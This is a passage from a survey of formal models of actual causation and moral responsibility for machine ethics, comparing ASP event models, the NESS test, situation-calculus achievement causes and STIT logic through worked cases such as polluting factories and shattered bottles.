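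### Does enabling a wrong cause it?

Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether John, too, caused the harm to Sam. Berreby and colleagues cite Michael Moore, and H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, for the view that people do not cause an evil if they merely enable someone else to cause it. John Gardner holds that complicity in another person's wrongdoing is a cause of that wrongdoing. The four relations as they stand fit the first view. One more rule, here without its time points, produces Gardner's:

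```
causes(E, U) :- enables(E, I), causes(I, U).
```

If E enables the volition I, and I causes the automatic event U, then E causes U. John now causes the harm along with Pat.

The rule covers much more than complicity, because it does not require the volition to be wrong or the enabler to know about it. Under this rule, if Pat needed a road to reach Sam's house, whoever built the road is a cause of the harm. But if every causal chain stops at a volition, a mob boss who orders a murder does not cause the death, even if he was certain that someone would obey. The but-for test supports Gardner's view of John's case. Pat would not have found Sam without the tip-off, so telling Pat was a cause in a structural equation model where Pat's action depends on John's.

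A supervisor can work without settling much of this dispute. The program records enabling under its own name, so an ethical rule can forbid knowingly enabling harm whatever its author thinks the word "cause" means. Sarmiento and colleagues keep the strong relation, which ends at an agent's volition, and give an example from bioethics where the difference in strength matters. In euthanasia the doctor administers the fatal dose, while in assisted suicide the patient's own decision comes between the doctor and the death.

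### Preventing only what was about to happen

A driver who stops a car has not prevented a collision if there was nobody on the road to hit. Berreby and colleagues therefore set three conditions for prevention:

1. The event ended a precondition of the outcome, or of an automatic event that would have led to the outcome.
2. All the other preconditions of the outcome held.
3. The outcome did not occur.

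In the trolley case, throwing the switch ends the fluent "the train is on section 0 of the main track". By the general laws of the train's movement, that fluent would have led, section by section, to the train being on section 4. The workmen are on section 4, so the other precondition of the crash holds, but no crash with them occurs. The program concludes that the switch prevented the crash by following the laws from one fluent to the next, whether or not those events took place. It does not have to simulate the story again without the switch.

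The second condition must specify when the other preconditions hold. Under the 2015 rule, an event did not count as prevention if a precondition was missing at any point in the story. A driver who braked for a pedestrian would not count as having prevented a collision if the pedestrian had stepped into the road only a moment earlier. Berreby and colleagues corrected this in the French article, which requires a moment after the preventing event when all the other preconditions hold. The corrected rule is too permissive, because that moment need not be when the car would have arrived. If the driver stops on an empty road and someone walks across it an hour later, the driver still counts as having prevented a collision.

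### Four tests over alternative scenarios

Berreby and colleagues call the four relations "blind" because none of them depends on what else could have happened, and they add four tests that compare the actual scenario with alternatives. The tests apply only when one of the relations already holds between a volition and an outcome, which reduces the number of pairs to check.

Write φ for the volition, t for its time and σ for the actual scenario. The outcome ψ is that an event occurs, if φ causes or enables it, or that an event does not occur, if φ prevents or excludes it. Now take all the scenarios in which agents perform the same actions as in σ before t. Let A(φ) be those that contain φ, and A(¬φ) those that do not. Let O(ψ) be the scenarios in which the outcome comes about at t or later, and O(¬ψ) those in which it does not. The tests are:

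- Counterfactual validity: if φ had been otherwise and all else had stayed the same, would the outcome have been different? Formally, `ov(σ, φ, t) ∈ O(¬ψ)`.
- Cruciality: was φ the only way to the outcome? `A(¬φ) ∩ O(ψ) = ∅`.
- Extrinsic necessity: would the outcome have come about without φ, whatever anyone did? `A(¬φ) ∩ O(¬ψ) = ∅`.
- Elicited necessity: once φ had happened, was the outcome unavoidable? `A(φ) ∩ O(¬ψ) = ∅`.

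The first test uses a single alternative, `ov(σ, φ, t)`, in which the program reverses φ. Agents still perform all their other actions, except those that have become impossible. If the change makes new actions possible, nobody takes them. The remaining tests cover every combination of choices from t onwards.

Berreby and colleagues illustrate the alternatives with a car wreck. Paul finds an injured driver. He gives first aid at time 1, moves the driver to safety at time 2 and calls for help at time 3, and the driver recovers fully. Paul cannot move the driver without first giving aid, because the driver would die, and he can call only after doing both. If he does not call, the driver recovers partially, and muscle rehabilitation then becomes possible and can complete the recovery. The program builds a tree of simulations by reversing one choice at a time:

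| Scenario | What Paul does | What happens to the driver |
|---|---|---|
| s0 (actual) | gives aid, moves the driver, calls | recovers fully |
| s1 | omits aid | dies |
| s2 | gives aid, omits the move | does not recover |
| s3 | gives aid, moves the driver, omits the call and the rehabilitation | recovers partially |
| s35 | gives aid, moves the driver, omits the call, provides rehabilitation | recovers partially, then fully |

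The digits in a name give the times of the reversed choices, so s35 differs from s0 at time 3 and from s3 at time 5.

Paul's call for help passes the test of counterfactual validity for the driver's full recovery, because without the call, and with nothing else changed, we are in s3, where the recovery is only partial. The call was not crucial, because the driver also recovers fully in s35, where Paul never calls. The full recovery was not extrinsically necessary either, since it does not happen in s3. But the call did make the full recovery necessary, because s0 is the only scenario in which Paul has given aid, moved the driver and called.

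The first aid is harder to assess. It enables Paul to move the driver, and the move enables the call. Both are volitions, so if the recovery depends only on the call, no relation connects the first aid to the recovery and the tests do not apply. If the modeller instead makes "the bleeding has stopped" a precondition of the recovery, the first aid is a cause, and its test results are nearly the reverse of the call's. It was crucial, because the driver dies without it, but it did not make the recovery necessary, because Paul could still have stopped after it, as he does in s2.

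The result of one test can determine the result of another. If a volition was crucial, no scenario without it leads to the outcome, so it was also counterfactually valid. If a volition was counterfactually valid, at least one scenario avoids the outcome, so the outcome was not extrinsically necessary.

According to Berreby and colleagues, counterfactual validity, cruciality and elicited necessity tend to increase responsibility, while extrinsic necessity tends to reduce it. They are less sure about the effect of cruciality. If a man starts using drugs and his doctor is the only person who could have noticed, nobody else can take the blame for missing it. If any of his relatives could have noticed, they might share the blame, but one could also say that they failed more badly as a group, because the problem was easier to spot.

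### Combining the two kinds of necessity

Extrinsic necessity concerns the situation without the volition, and elicited necessity the situation with it. Together they give four cases:

| Without the volition | With the volition | Effect on responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome avoidable | Outcome avoidable | None |
| Outcome unavoidable | Outcome unavoidable | Reduced |
| Outcome avoidable | Outcome unavoidable | Increased |
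| Outcome unavoidable | Outcome avoidable | Open to debate |

A cook lights an oven and leaves. If nobody else can get into the kitchen to turn it off, the cook has made an avoidable fire unavoidable. If a baker on the next shift could turn it off, the fire remains avoidable until the baker fails to show up, and the cook's act made it possible but not unavoidable.

The last row is odd because the volition led to the outcome but was also the only chance of avoiding it. For example, a surgeon might operate on a patient who would otherwise certainly die, and the patient might then die of a wound infection because a nurse did not give antibiotics. The operation is part of the causal chain that led to the death. Berreby and colleagues suggest that we might rightly see such an act as an attempt to avoid the outcome.

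Some of Berreby and colleagues' informal examples fit their formal tests badly. Two of their cases of extrinsic necessity are a person who pockets money from the floor and says that someone else would have taken it anyway, and a mobster who commits a murder and says that another mobster would have done it. They comment that it would still seem right to condemn the murderer. But their definition covers everything that other agents could do, and the other mobster could have refused. The death was therefore avoidable, and the excuse fails whatever its moral weight. It succeeds only if the modeller represents the other mobster as an automatic event. Similarly, they describe a jaywalker on a highway whom a second car would have hit if the first had not. The second car makes the collision necessary only if its driver has no choice in the model.

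The result also depends on how much time the model covers, because the rules check whether the outcome occurs at any point after the volition, up to the model's last time point. Berreby and colleagues observe that people typically judge assisted suicide less harshly than other homicides when the patient was terminally ill and would have died anyway. If the model stops a week after the killing, the patient's death may count as avoidable. If it runs for a century, everyone's death is extrinsically necessary, so the reduction applies to every killing.

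### Inferred causes and unsolved cases

The best argument for this approach is that the modeller doesn't write the causal verdicts into the program. In their French article, Berreby and colleagues use the same causal rules for the medical dilemma and the trolley problem, and change only the domain descriptions. The modeller still has a lot of influence, because they set the preconditions and priorities and decide which events are automatic and which are volitions. But these are claims about how the world works, and someone who knows about trains or livers can check them without having a view on who is to blame.

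Berreby and colleagues leave preemption and overdetermination to later work, but their model already handles some cases correctly. If Suzy's rock breaks the bottle while Billy stands by, her throw is a cause because it broke the bottle, whatever Billy would have done. The model is wrong about overdetermined prevention. Suppose an explosion needs both fuel and a spark, and two safety devices trip at the same moment, one cutting off the fuel and the other the spark. Each device fails the second condition for prevention because the other has removed a remaining precondition, so neither counts as preventing the explosion. The but-for test fails in the same way for the two fires that reach a house together.

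The rules can also count too many causes. Suppose Ann opens a gas tap, Ben closes it, Carl opens it again, and a spark then sets off an explosion. The program counts Ann as a cause along with Carl, because it links her action to the fluent "gas is on", and this fluent to the explosion, without checking that the gas stayed on in between. Sarmiento and colleagues rule this out by requiring the fluent to stay true from the event that produced it until the effect.

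The model also cannot represent simultaneous choices, because the numbering of its scenario tree assumes that only one volition is possible at a time. This excludes cases such as two bystanders who both stand and watch a child drown. Berreby and colleagues plan to extend the model to sets of volitions by one agent or by a coalition. They explain that responsibility for an overdetermined harm depends on who created it. Two agents may share responsibility if either one's act would have been enough for the harm, but a single agent who arranged both sufficient causes should not be held any less responsible.

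Berreby and colleagues also leave uncertainty for later work, and they say that their model handles intention only implicitly. Their cook is blameworthy largely because he knows that nobody can get into the kitchen, but the test for elicited necessity gives the same result for a cook who wrongly believes that the baker is on the way. The model still supports finer judgements of responsibility than a single causal verdict would. For example, they use it to encode a definition from STIT logic, under which an agent is responsible for an outcome if the agent made it necessary and it was not necessary before.

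## Actual causes in action languages: the NESS test and achievement causes

Sarmiento and colleagues handle overdetermination with the NESS test, under which a cause must be a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that is sufficient for the outcome, but need not be necessary for the outcome itself. Suppose two fires reach a house together. Either fire, combined with dry timber and the absence of rain, is enough to burn the house down, but the dry timber and absence of rain are not enough without a fire. Both fires are therefore causes.

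### From Hume's regularities to Wright's test

Hume gave two definitions of a cause, one of which is the source of the but-for test. The other defines a cause as an object followed by another, where objects like the first always precede objects like the second. This definition depends on regularities, not on what would have happened otherwise. In 1843, John Stuart Mill added that several different sets of conditions may each be enough for the same result, and he took the cause to be the whole set. The philosopher J. L. Mackie counted each element of the set as a cause. In the 1980s, Wright developed these ideas into a test for tort law, in response to the failures of the but-for test.

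Wright's notion of sufficiency is causal and not just logical. A set of conditions is causally sufficient if it satisfies the whole "if" part of a causal law. If there is never smoke without fire, smoke is logically sufficient for fire. But no causal law leads from smoke to fire, so smoke does not cause fire.

The conditions must also actually hold, which handles preemption if each condition is tied to a time, as it is in an action language. Suppose again that Suzy and Billy both throw and her rock arrives first. Billy's throw would be part of a sufficient set if the bottle were intact when his rock arrived, but by then it has shattered. Without times, "Billy threw accurately" and "there was an intact bottle" are both true, so his throw seems to qualify as a cause.

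According to Sarmiento and colleagues, even Pearl accepts that the NESS test captures a basic intuition about causation. Critics have instead rejected the use of logical necessity and sufficiency to formalise it. Bochman (2018), in *Actual Causality in a Logical Setting*, formalised the test in the causal calculus, a logic of causal rules, and Beckers did so with structural equations. Sarmiento and colleagues brought it to action languages in *Action Languages Based Actual Causality in Ethical Decision Making Contexts* and translated their definition into an ASP program.

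### States, events and actual effects

In their language, a state makes every fluent either true or false. Time advances in steps, and all the events at time t together turn the state at t into the state at t+1. Several agents can therefore act at once, which the scenario tree of Berreby and colleagues does not allow. Each event has:

- Preconditions, which can combine facts with "and" and "or".
- Triggering conditions. For an automatic event, these are the same as its preconditions. For an action, they also include the agent's decision to perform it.
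- Effects, which are facts that the event makes true or false.

If two events would interfere because one makes a fluent true and the other makes it false, a priority between them can determine which one occurs.

An event's actual effects are those of its effects that did not already hold:

```
actualEff(e, S) = { l : l is an effect of e, and l is not in state S }
```

Pressing "on" when the light is already on therefore has no actual effects, although the press remains in the trace.

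When the program traces an outcome back to a fact that holds at the start, it needs to find a cause for that fact. The language therefore places an artificial event at time −1 for each initial fact. For example, if a machine was already broken at the start, the trace contains an event that stands for whatever broke it.

### Three definitions, each built on the last

The basic definition links an event to a fact. A literal is a fluent or its negation. Take a formula ψ that is true at some time, and write it as a list of alternatives joined by "or", where each alternative is a group of literals joined by "and". Each group is a minimal set of facts that is enough for ψ. Sarmiento and colleagues call such a set a backing. They prove that an event e at time t is a *direct NESS-cause* of ψ at a later time t′ if and only if:

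1. one of the alternatives is true at t′;
2. e makes some literal l in that alternative true;
3. l was false at t;
4. l stays true from t+1 up to t′.

The true alternative is the sufficient set of actual conditions, l is a necessary element of it, and e is the event that supplied l. Condition 4 excludes Ann in the gas tap example because the gas did not stay on after she opened the tap.

If two events make the same literal true at the same step, each is a direct cause. So when two rocks shatter a bottle at the same instant, each is a cause, whereas under Halpern's 2015 definition each is only part of a cause. A rule against causing harm can be simpler in this model because it doesn't have to mention parts of causes.

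Direct causes are often automatic events, such as a train crash, and an ethical supervisor needs to find the actions behind them. An event is therefore a *NESS-cause* of ψ if it is a direct NESS-cause of ψ, or if it is a NESS-cause of the triggering conditions of an automatic event that is a NESS-cause of ψ. The program works backwards from trigger to trigger. It stops at an action, because the agent's decision ends the chain, or at one of the artificial events at time −1.

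Finally, the *actual causes* of an event are the NESS-causes of its triggering conditions. Sarmiento and colleagues suggest that replacing "triggering conditions" with "preconditions" in this definition would give the relation "enables". If a burglar can enter only through an open door, someone who forgot to close it enabled the burglary without causing it. Sarmiento and colleagues leave "enables" and "prevents" to later work.

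### Two factories and a lake

In their main example, one factory makes connected speakers and provides jobs, and another makes medicines. Both produce wastewater that can end up in a lake. The medicine factory has a treatment plant for its wastewater, but the plant is out of service. Besides the two actions of starting production, the domain description contains two automatic events:

- Wastewater flows into the lake if there is wastewater from the speaker factory, or if there is wastewater from the medicine factory and the treatment plant is out of service. This raises the lake's pollution above a threshold.
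- The drinking-water plant fails if the pollution is above the threshold, and the villagers then have no drinking water.

Suppose both factories start at time 0. The trace is:

| Time | Facts that are new at this time | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Treatment plant out of service | Both factories start |
| 1 | Jobs, medicines, wastewater from both factories | Discharge |
| 2 | Lake above the threshold | Water plant fails; discharge continues |
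| 3 | No drinking water | |

The published trace leaves out the second discharge at time 2. Under the language's rules, this discharge must occur because the wastewater is still there and automatic events occur whenever their conditions hold, but the discharge has no actual effect.

To find the causes of the harm at time 3, the program starts with its direct cause, the failure of the water plant at time 2. The pollution of the lake triggered that failure, and the discharge at time 1 directly caused the pollution. The trigger for the discharge has two alternatives, and both were true. One contains a single fact, supplied by the speaker factory. The other contains two facts, one supplied by the medicine factory and one by the breakdown of the treatment plant, which happened before the start of the model. Both factories and whatever broke the treatment plant are therefore NESS-causes of the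 harm and actual causes of the water plant's failure. Under the but-for test, neither factory is a cause, because the other would have polluted the lake anyway.

In the other version, the speaker factory starts at time 0 and the medicine factory at time 1:

| Time | Facts that are new at this time | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Treatment plant out of service | Speaker factory starts |
| 1 | Jobs, speaker wastewater | Discharge; medicine factory starts |
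| 2 | Lake above the threshold, medicines, medicine wastewater | Water plant fails; discharge continues |
| 3 | No drinking water | |

The medicine factory is an actual cause of the discharge at time 2, since its wastewater satisfies one of the alternatives in the trigger. But the lake is already above the threshold, so this discharge has no actual effect, and the causal chain from the medicine factory ends there. Only the speaker factory caused the harm. Under the but-for test, by contrast, neither factory caused it.

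The medicine factory does not count as a cause because the model records only whether the lake is above the threshold, not how far above. It would still not count if the speaker factory later closed and the medicine wastewater alone kept the lake polluted. The result also depends on the length of the time step, since a longer step could make both factories start at the same time in the model.

### The program and its guarantees

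The complete ASP program has four parts: the scenario, the domain description, the rules that simulate events, and the rules that find causes. Only the first two change from story to story. To switch from one version of the lake story to the other, the programmer changes a single fact, `performs(prod_m, 0)`, to `performs(prod_m, 1)`.

These are the main causal rules, with some names shortened. `o(E,T)` stands for the occurrence of event E at time T, and `h(G,T)` for the truth of G at time T:

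```
direct(o(E,T), h(F,T+1)) :- initiated(E,F,T).
direct(X, h(L,T+1)) :- direct(X, h(L,T)), inertia(h(L,T), h(L,T+1)).
direct(X, h(G,T)) :- direct(X, h(P,T)), part(h(P,T), h(G,T)).

ness(X, h(G,T)) :- direct(X, h(G,T)).
ness(X, h(G,T)) :- actual(X,Y), ness(Y, h(G,T)).
actual(X, o(E,T)) :- ness(X, h(C,T)), happens(E,C,T), auto(E,C,Effects).
```

Under the first rule, an event that makes a fluent true directly causes it to be true at the next step. The rule covers only actual effects, because `initiated` holds only if the fluent was false before. A matching rule, not shown here, covers events that make a fluent false. The second rule carries the causal link forward for as long as the literal stays true. The third passes the link from a literal to a larger formula, and if the formula is joined by "or", only through alternatives that are true.

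The `ness` and `actual` rules produce the chain by referring to each other. In the version where both factories start together, `actual` links the medicine factory to the discharge at time 1, and the second `ness` rule then makes the factory a cause of everything this discharge caused. Because `actual` requires the later event to be automatic (`auto`), no chain passes through an agent's action.

Sarmiento and colleagues prove that the program is sound (every causal link it derives satisfies the definitions) and complete (it derives every link that does). The proofs cover formulas written as alternatives joined by "or", provided that the formula can be true, contains no tautology, and has no alternative that implies another. The last condition excludes formulas such as "a, or a and b". If both facts were true, the program would count whatever produced b as a cause, although a is enough by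 itself. The theorems do not show that the definitions capture causation, or that a particular domain description is correct. If the modeller forgets that the treatment plant is out of service, the program will derive that the medicine factory did no harm, because that follows from the false description.

### Achievement causes

Batusov and Soutchanski (2018), in *Situation Calculus Semantics for Actual Causality*, start instead from the intuition that an action is a cause if it turns an outcome from false to true and no later action in the story turns it back. They call such an action an achievement cause.

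They work in the situation calculus, a logic of action that John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes proposed in 1969. A situation is a history, the list of all actions performed since the start. Each fluent has an axiom that gives its value after any action. For a light, it would be:

```
Light(do(a, s)) ↔ a = press_on ∨ (Light(s) ∧ a ≠ press_off)
```

Here `do(a, s)` is the situation that results from performing action `a` in situation `s`. The light is on after `a` if `a` turned it on, or if it was already on and `a` did not turn it off.

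The axiom also allows regression, which replaces a statement about the situation after an action with an equivalent statement about the situation before it. After finding the action that achieved the outcome, Batusov and Soutchanski use regression to work out what had to be true just before that action for it to have this result. They add the action's preconditions and look for the earlier action that achieved this combined condition. Repeating the procedure gives a chain of causes that runs back towards the start.

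Suppose the match is dropped before the lightning strikes in the forest fire example. If the fire needs both, the outbreak of fire achieves the outcome. Just before the outbreak, "match and lightning" had to be true, and the lightning achieved that. Before the lightning, the match had to have been dropped, so the causal chain is match, lightning, outbreak. If either is enough, the condition before the outbreak is "match or lightning". The match achieved this, so the lightning is not a cause. Batusov and Soutchanski point out that this approach handles preemption without supposing what might have happened. When the order is unspecified, they recommend considering every order that fits the story. But if the match and the lightning arrive in the same instant, no order fits, and they say that a broader definition would need explicit time and concurrent actions.

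Others have since extended the approach to agents who act at the same time (Karimian, Khan and Lespérance, *On the Semantics of Actual Causality in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures*) and to quantities that change continuously (Khan, Mehmood and Zilles, 2026, *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains*). Khan and colleagues also connect the approach to the but-for test. If we remove the action that achieved the outcome, along with the actions it preempted, the outcome no longer follows.

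Batusov and Soutchanski also claim an exact match with Halpern's 2015 definition. They translate a structural equation model into the situation calculus by treating the calculation of each variable as an action. On their account, a variable's value is a complete cause if its calculation is in the chain for every possible order of calculation, and part of a cause if it is in the chain for at least one order. This works for the forest fire, but they only sketch the proof, and Billy's two doctors appear to be a counterexample. Whether Billy is alive on Wednesday depends on Tuesday's treatment, which depends on Monday's, so the program must calculate Monday's treatment first, then Tuesday's, then whether Billy is alive. Monday's treatment is in the chain every time, yet by Halpern's definition it did not cause Billy to be alive.

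### Keeping an outcome in place

An achievement cause explains how an outcome came about but not why it lasted. Batusov and Soutchanski therefore also describe maintenance causes, which protect an existing outcome from something that could have ended it. They define these formally in the slides of *Logical Foundations for Actual Causality* (2019).

A threat is an action that occurs while the outcome holds and does not end it, but could have ended it in some other situation. A maintenance cause is an action that achieved the condition that let the outcome survive the threat. In one example, an outcome requires at least two electrical signals to be high. Signals 1, 2 and 3 go high in turn, and then signal 1 goes low. The outcome begins when signal 2 goes high. Signal 1 going low is a threat, since it would have ended the outcome if only signals 1 and 2 had been high. Raising signal 3 was a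 maintenance cause because it meant that two signals were still high after signal 1 went low.

The full set of actual causes includes achievement causes, maintenance causes and the causes of both. If a condition was true throughout the story, Batusov and Soutchanski attribute it to an "unknowable cause" hidden in the initial situation.

### Three switches in parallel

Sarmiento and colleagues compare the two approaches on a circuit modelled on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment. A person is strapped to electrodes, and current flows if the power source is on and at least one of three parallel switches is closed. Four other people each control one component.

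| Time | State of the circuit | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Switch 1 closed, everything else open or off | Switch 1 opens; switch 2 closes |
| 1 | Switch 2 closed | Switch 3 closes; the source comes on |
| 2 | Switches 2 and 3 closed, source on | The person receives a shock |

By the NESS definition, the causes of the shock are closing switch 2, closing switch 3 and turning on the source. At time 2, the source is on and switches 2 and 3 are closed. The source being on and either of these switches being closed is enough for the shock. Switch 1 is open by then, so its starting position is not part of either combination.

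Sarmiento and colleagues considered leaving switch 3 out of the causes, since switch 2 was already closed. They decided that this would confuse causation with responsibility. The person at switch 3 may be less responsible, or not responsible at all, because switch 2 was closed first, but Sarmiento and colleagues leave that question to Wright's inquiry into limits on liability.

They report that under Batusov and Soutchanski's approach, the starting position of switch 1 and turning on the source would instead be achievement causes, and closing switch 2 would be a maintenance cause. They leave switch 3 out of this comparison because it closes at the same moment the source comes on. They find it unacceptable to count switch 1 as a cause, since it was open when the current flowed.

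This verdict about switch 1 depends on an order that the story doesn't give. Actions in the situation calculus come one at a time, so one of the two events at time 0 has to go first:

- If switch 2 closes before switch 1 opens, some switch is closed throughout. The source of that condition lies in the initial situation. Opening switch 1 is a threat, and closing switch 2 is the maintenance cause that protected the circuit from it. This is the reading that Sarmiento and colleagues give.
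- If switch 1 opens first, there is a moment when no switch is closed. Closing switch 2 then achieves the condition, and the starting position of switch 1 is no longer a cause.

Switch 3 is not a cause in either order, because another switch was already closed. The approaches do disagree here, because Batusov and Soutchanski look for what made the condition "some switch is closed" true, whichever switch it was, while Sarmiento and colleagues look separately at each alternative that is true at the end.

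Suppose someone moves a toy block from the table onto a second block, and then onto a third. Batusov and Soutchanski accept that, on their view, the first move caused the block to be on top of some other block and preempted the second move. Under the NESS definition, the second move is the cause instead, because the block is no longer where the first move put it.

The circuit also shows why the inertia rule in the ASP program applies only to literals. If the source had been on from the start, the person would have been shocked throughout. A rule that carried causes forward for the whole formula would then have kept switch 1's starting position as a cause even after the switch was open.

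But the modeller's choice of fluents can bring the same result back. Suppose the domain description has a separate fluent, "there is a closed path". One automatic event makes it true when any switch is closed, and another makes it false when all are open. Switch 1 is closed at time 0, so the fluent becomes true at time 1 and stays true. The NESS program now gives the starting position of switch 1 and turning on the source as the causes of the shock, and leaves out switches 2 and 3.

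The lake example works the same way. Both factories act on a single fluent, the pollution of the lake, so the factory that started first is the only cause, and its starting first is a causal fact rather than a ground for limiting liability. Sarmiento and colleagues could reply that a lake stays polluted by itself, while a path stays closed only as long as some switch is closed. That is a good reason not to treat the path's being closed as a lasting fact, but their language assumes that every fluent lasts until an event changes it, so the modeller has to notice the difference.

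### Rejoining tracks and other people's actions

Batusov and Soutchanski's approach does better with the engineer who diverts a train between two tracks that rejoin. Regression from the train's arrival leads back to the condition that the train is on the left or right track. Before the fork, this becomes "the switch is set to the left, or it is not", which is always true. No action was needed to make it true, so the engineer did not cause the train to arrive.

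In the language of Sarmiento and colleagues, an event's effects cannot depend on circumstances. The modeller therefore needs one automatic event that takes the train left if the switch is set to the left, and another that takes it right otherwise. The engineer's action triggers the event that takes the train left, and the train arrives from there, so by the NESS definition the engineer caused its arrival. If a runaway train would reach the same victims by either track, a supervisor using this model would count the diversion as a cause of their deaths.

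The approaches also differ in how they treat agents. Batusov and Soutchanski do not formally distinguish an agent's actions from natural events, and their causal chains can include both. Khan and colleagues give the example of a nuclear plant whose cooling system fails, is repaired and fails again. The system can fail only when it is working and be repaired only when it is down, so the causes of its final outage include both the repair and the first failure. Similarly, if Pat needs John's tip-off to harm Sam, the tip-off is in the chain of achievement causes. In the model of Sarmiento and colleagues, the chain stops at Pat's action.

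## Logics of agency and strategic responsibility

When John tells Pat where Sam is, he does not guarantee that Pat will harm Sam, because Pat can still decide not to. In the event models, a causal chain from John therefore ends at Pat's action. Logicians of agency build their whole account on this idea of a guarantee, holding that an agent brings about an outcome if the agent's choice ensures it, whatever anyone else does. STIT, the logic of "seeing to it that", grew out of articles by the philosophers Nuel Belnap, Michael Perloff and Ming Xu.

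### Moments, histories and choices

STIT represents time as a tree. Each branching point is a moment, and a history is one complete path through the tree. Many histories pass through the same moment because the future is still open there. An agent's options at a moment divide these histories into groups called choice cells. By acting, the agent selects one cell and rules out every history outside it. Other agents and chance determine which of the remaining histories becomes actual.

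A sentence such as "the fish will die" can be true on one history and false on another, so a STIT formula is true or false at a moment m on a history h. There are three basic operators:

- `□φ` is true if φ is true on every history through m. The matter is then settled.
- `[i]φ`, the Chellas operator, is true if φ is true on every history in the cell that agent i selects on h.
- `[i dstit]φ`, the deliberative operator, is true if `[i]φ` is true and `□φ` is false.

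Under the Chellas operator, every agent counts as seeing to it that two and two make four. The deliberative operator, which John Horty and Belnap studied in a 1995 article, excludes such cases by requiring that the outcome could have been different.

The same language can express what an agent could do. If `◇` means "on at least one history through m", then `◇[i]φ` means that agent i has an option that guarantees φ. *Neighbourhood semantics and axioms for strategic fragment of classical stit logic* (2022) gives the usual name for this, "causal ability".

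### One barrel or two

Suppose Mia and Leo stand beside a fish pond, each with a barrel of solvent. At the same moment, each of them either pours the solvent in or keeps it. If one barrel is enough to kill the fish, there are four possible histories:

| | Leo pours | Leo keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Mia pours** | fish die | fish die |
| **Mia keeps** | fish die | fish live |

Mia and Leo both pour. Mia's choice leaves open the two histories in the top row, and the fish die in both, so `[Mia] die` is true. Leo's choice leaves open the two histories in the left-hand column, and the fish die in both of those too. The fish's death was not settled beforehand, since they would have lived if both barrels had stayed closed. Mia and Leo therefore each see to it that the fish die, by either operator, although neither caused the death under the but-for test.

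Now suppose that it takes both barrels to kill the fish:

| | Leo pours | Leo keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Mia pours** | fish die | fish live |
| **Mia keeps** | fish live | fish live |

Mia and Leo both pour again. The top row now contains a history in which the fish live, so neither of them sees to it that the fish die. Yet each passes the but-for test and is a cause under both Halpern's 2015 definition and the NESS test.

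A rule against seeing to it that the fish die would forbid both acts in the first case and neither in the second. To cover the second case, the rule has to apply to groups. A group's choice cell contains only the histories that all its members' choices leave open. When Mia and Leo both pour, their cell contains only the history in the top left-hand corner, so together they see to it that the fish die. A group made up of Mia, Leo and any passer-by also sees to it that the fish die, so the rule should apply to the smallest group that guarantees the outcome.

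### Choices that nobody else can make

Standard STIT assumes that agents choose independently, so each option open to one agent is compatible with every option open to the others at that moment. Xu's reason for this, cited by Sergot (2021), is that an option is a real alternative for an agent only if taking it is entirely up to that agent.

This assumption has a strong consequence for two different agents x and y:

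```
[x][y]φ → □φ
```

If x sees to it that y sees to it that φ, then φ was settled anyway, because x's cell overlaps with every cell that y could choose, and so φ must be true throughout all of them. A mob boss therefore cannot see to it that a subordinate commits a murder, however certain he is that the subordinate will obey. A rule about giving orders needs some other relation, such as Berreby and colleagues' "enables".

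Sergot thinks independence is easy to give up, and gives an example of a moment without it, in which two agents can each act or not but cannot both act. Two robots at a doorway with room for only one would be in this position. If the first robot goes through, the second stays out on every remaining history, so the first has seen to it that the second stays out. Berreby and colleagues would say that the first robot excluded the second robot's action.

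### Active causal responsibility

In *A logical analysis of responsibility attribution*, Emiliano Lorini, Dominique Longin and Eunate Mayor use STIT to analyse how people assign responsibility to themselves and others, and how this leads to emotions such as guilt and pride. They hold an agent actively causally responsible for an outcome if the agent sees to it and the outcome could have been avoided if agents had acted differently. These are the two conditions of the deliberative operator.

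Berreby and colleagues rebuild this definition in one ASP rule, here with some arguments left out:

```
activeResp(I,U) :- necessary(inc,I,U), notNecessary(exc,I,U), auto(U).
```

An agent is actively responsible for an outcome U if the agent's volition, I, made U unavoidable (elicited necessity) and U was otherwise avoidable (absence of extrinsic necessity). A cook who lights an oven that nobody else can reach is therefore actively responsible for the fire.

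The rule is narrower than the STIT definition in two ways. The condition `auto(U)` requires the outcome to be an automatic event, so nobody is actively responsible for another agent's decision. One of the four causal relations must also already connect the volition to the outcome, which STIT does not require.

### The rock that arrived too late

The missing connection leads to the main objection to basic STIT. Streit observes in *Responsibility in NonProbabilistic STIT* that STIT logics allow some counterfactual reasoning but cannot fully encode causal reasoning as structural models can. Whether `[i]φ` is true depends only on which histories contain the outcome, not on how the outcome comes about in each.

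Suppose Billy throws a slow rock at a bottle, and nobody can stop it. A moment later, Suzy throws a faster rock, which arrives first and shatters the bottle. Once Billy has thrown, the bottle shatters on every remaining history, so he sees to it that the bottle shatters. The shattering is already settled when Suzy throws, so she does not see to it under the deliberative operator. STIT therefore attributes the shattering to Billy's throw, even though Suzy's rock broke the bottle. Berreby and colleagues' rule attributes it to neither throw. Billy's throw has no causal connection to the shattering, and Suzy's throw fails the second condition because the bottle would have broken without it.

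One reply is that STIT does not aim to identify actual causes. Billy did make the breakage unavoidable, and someone judging his conduct may care about that more than about whose rock arrived first. This reply does not help with Suzy, who did break the bottle. The terminology can obscure the difference between ensuring an outcome and actually contributing to it, because, as Khan and colleagues point out, some researchers use "causal responsibility" for the first and others for the second.

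Others accept the objection and add causal structure to STIT. Canavotto (2020), in *Where Responsibility Takes You*, presents a refinement developed with Alexandru Baltag and Sonja Smets. She argues that STIT has difficulties when agents do not act independently of one another. Suppose Alice shoots and kills Dan, while a bodyguard who could have pulled him out of the way does nothing. Alice's choice leaves open a history in which the bodyguard saves Dan, so by basic STIT she does not see to his death.

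The refinement adds types of action, such as shooting or pulling someone away, and a relation of opposing between them. An action has expected results, which it brings about if nothing opposes it. Dan's death is an expected result of the shooting, and pulling him away opposes the shooting. Three new operators then express three kinds of responsibility:

- Potential responsibility depends on the expected results of what the agent does.
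- Strong responsibility uses the but-for test.
- Plain responsibility uses the NESS test.

Mia and Leo can now both be responsible in both versions of the pond case. If one barrel is enough, they pass the NESS test, and if both are needed, they pass the but-for test as well. But the modeller has to state which actions oppose which. In the case of the two rocks, the modeller would have to specify that Suzy's throw opposes Billy's, which is close to specifying whose rock broke the bottle. Sergot's *Actual Cause and Chancy Causation in Stit* (2022) also addresses this problem and offers a preliminary account of actual cause.

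### Adding knowledge and obligation

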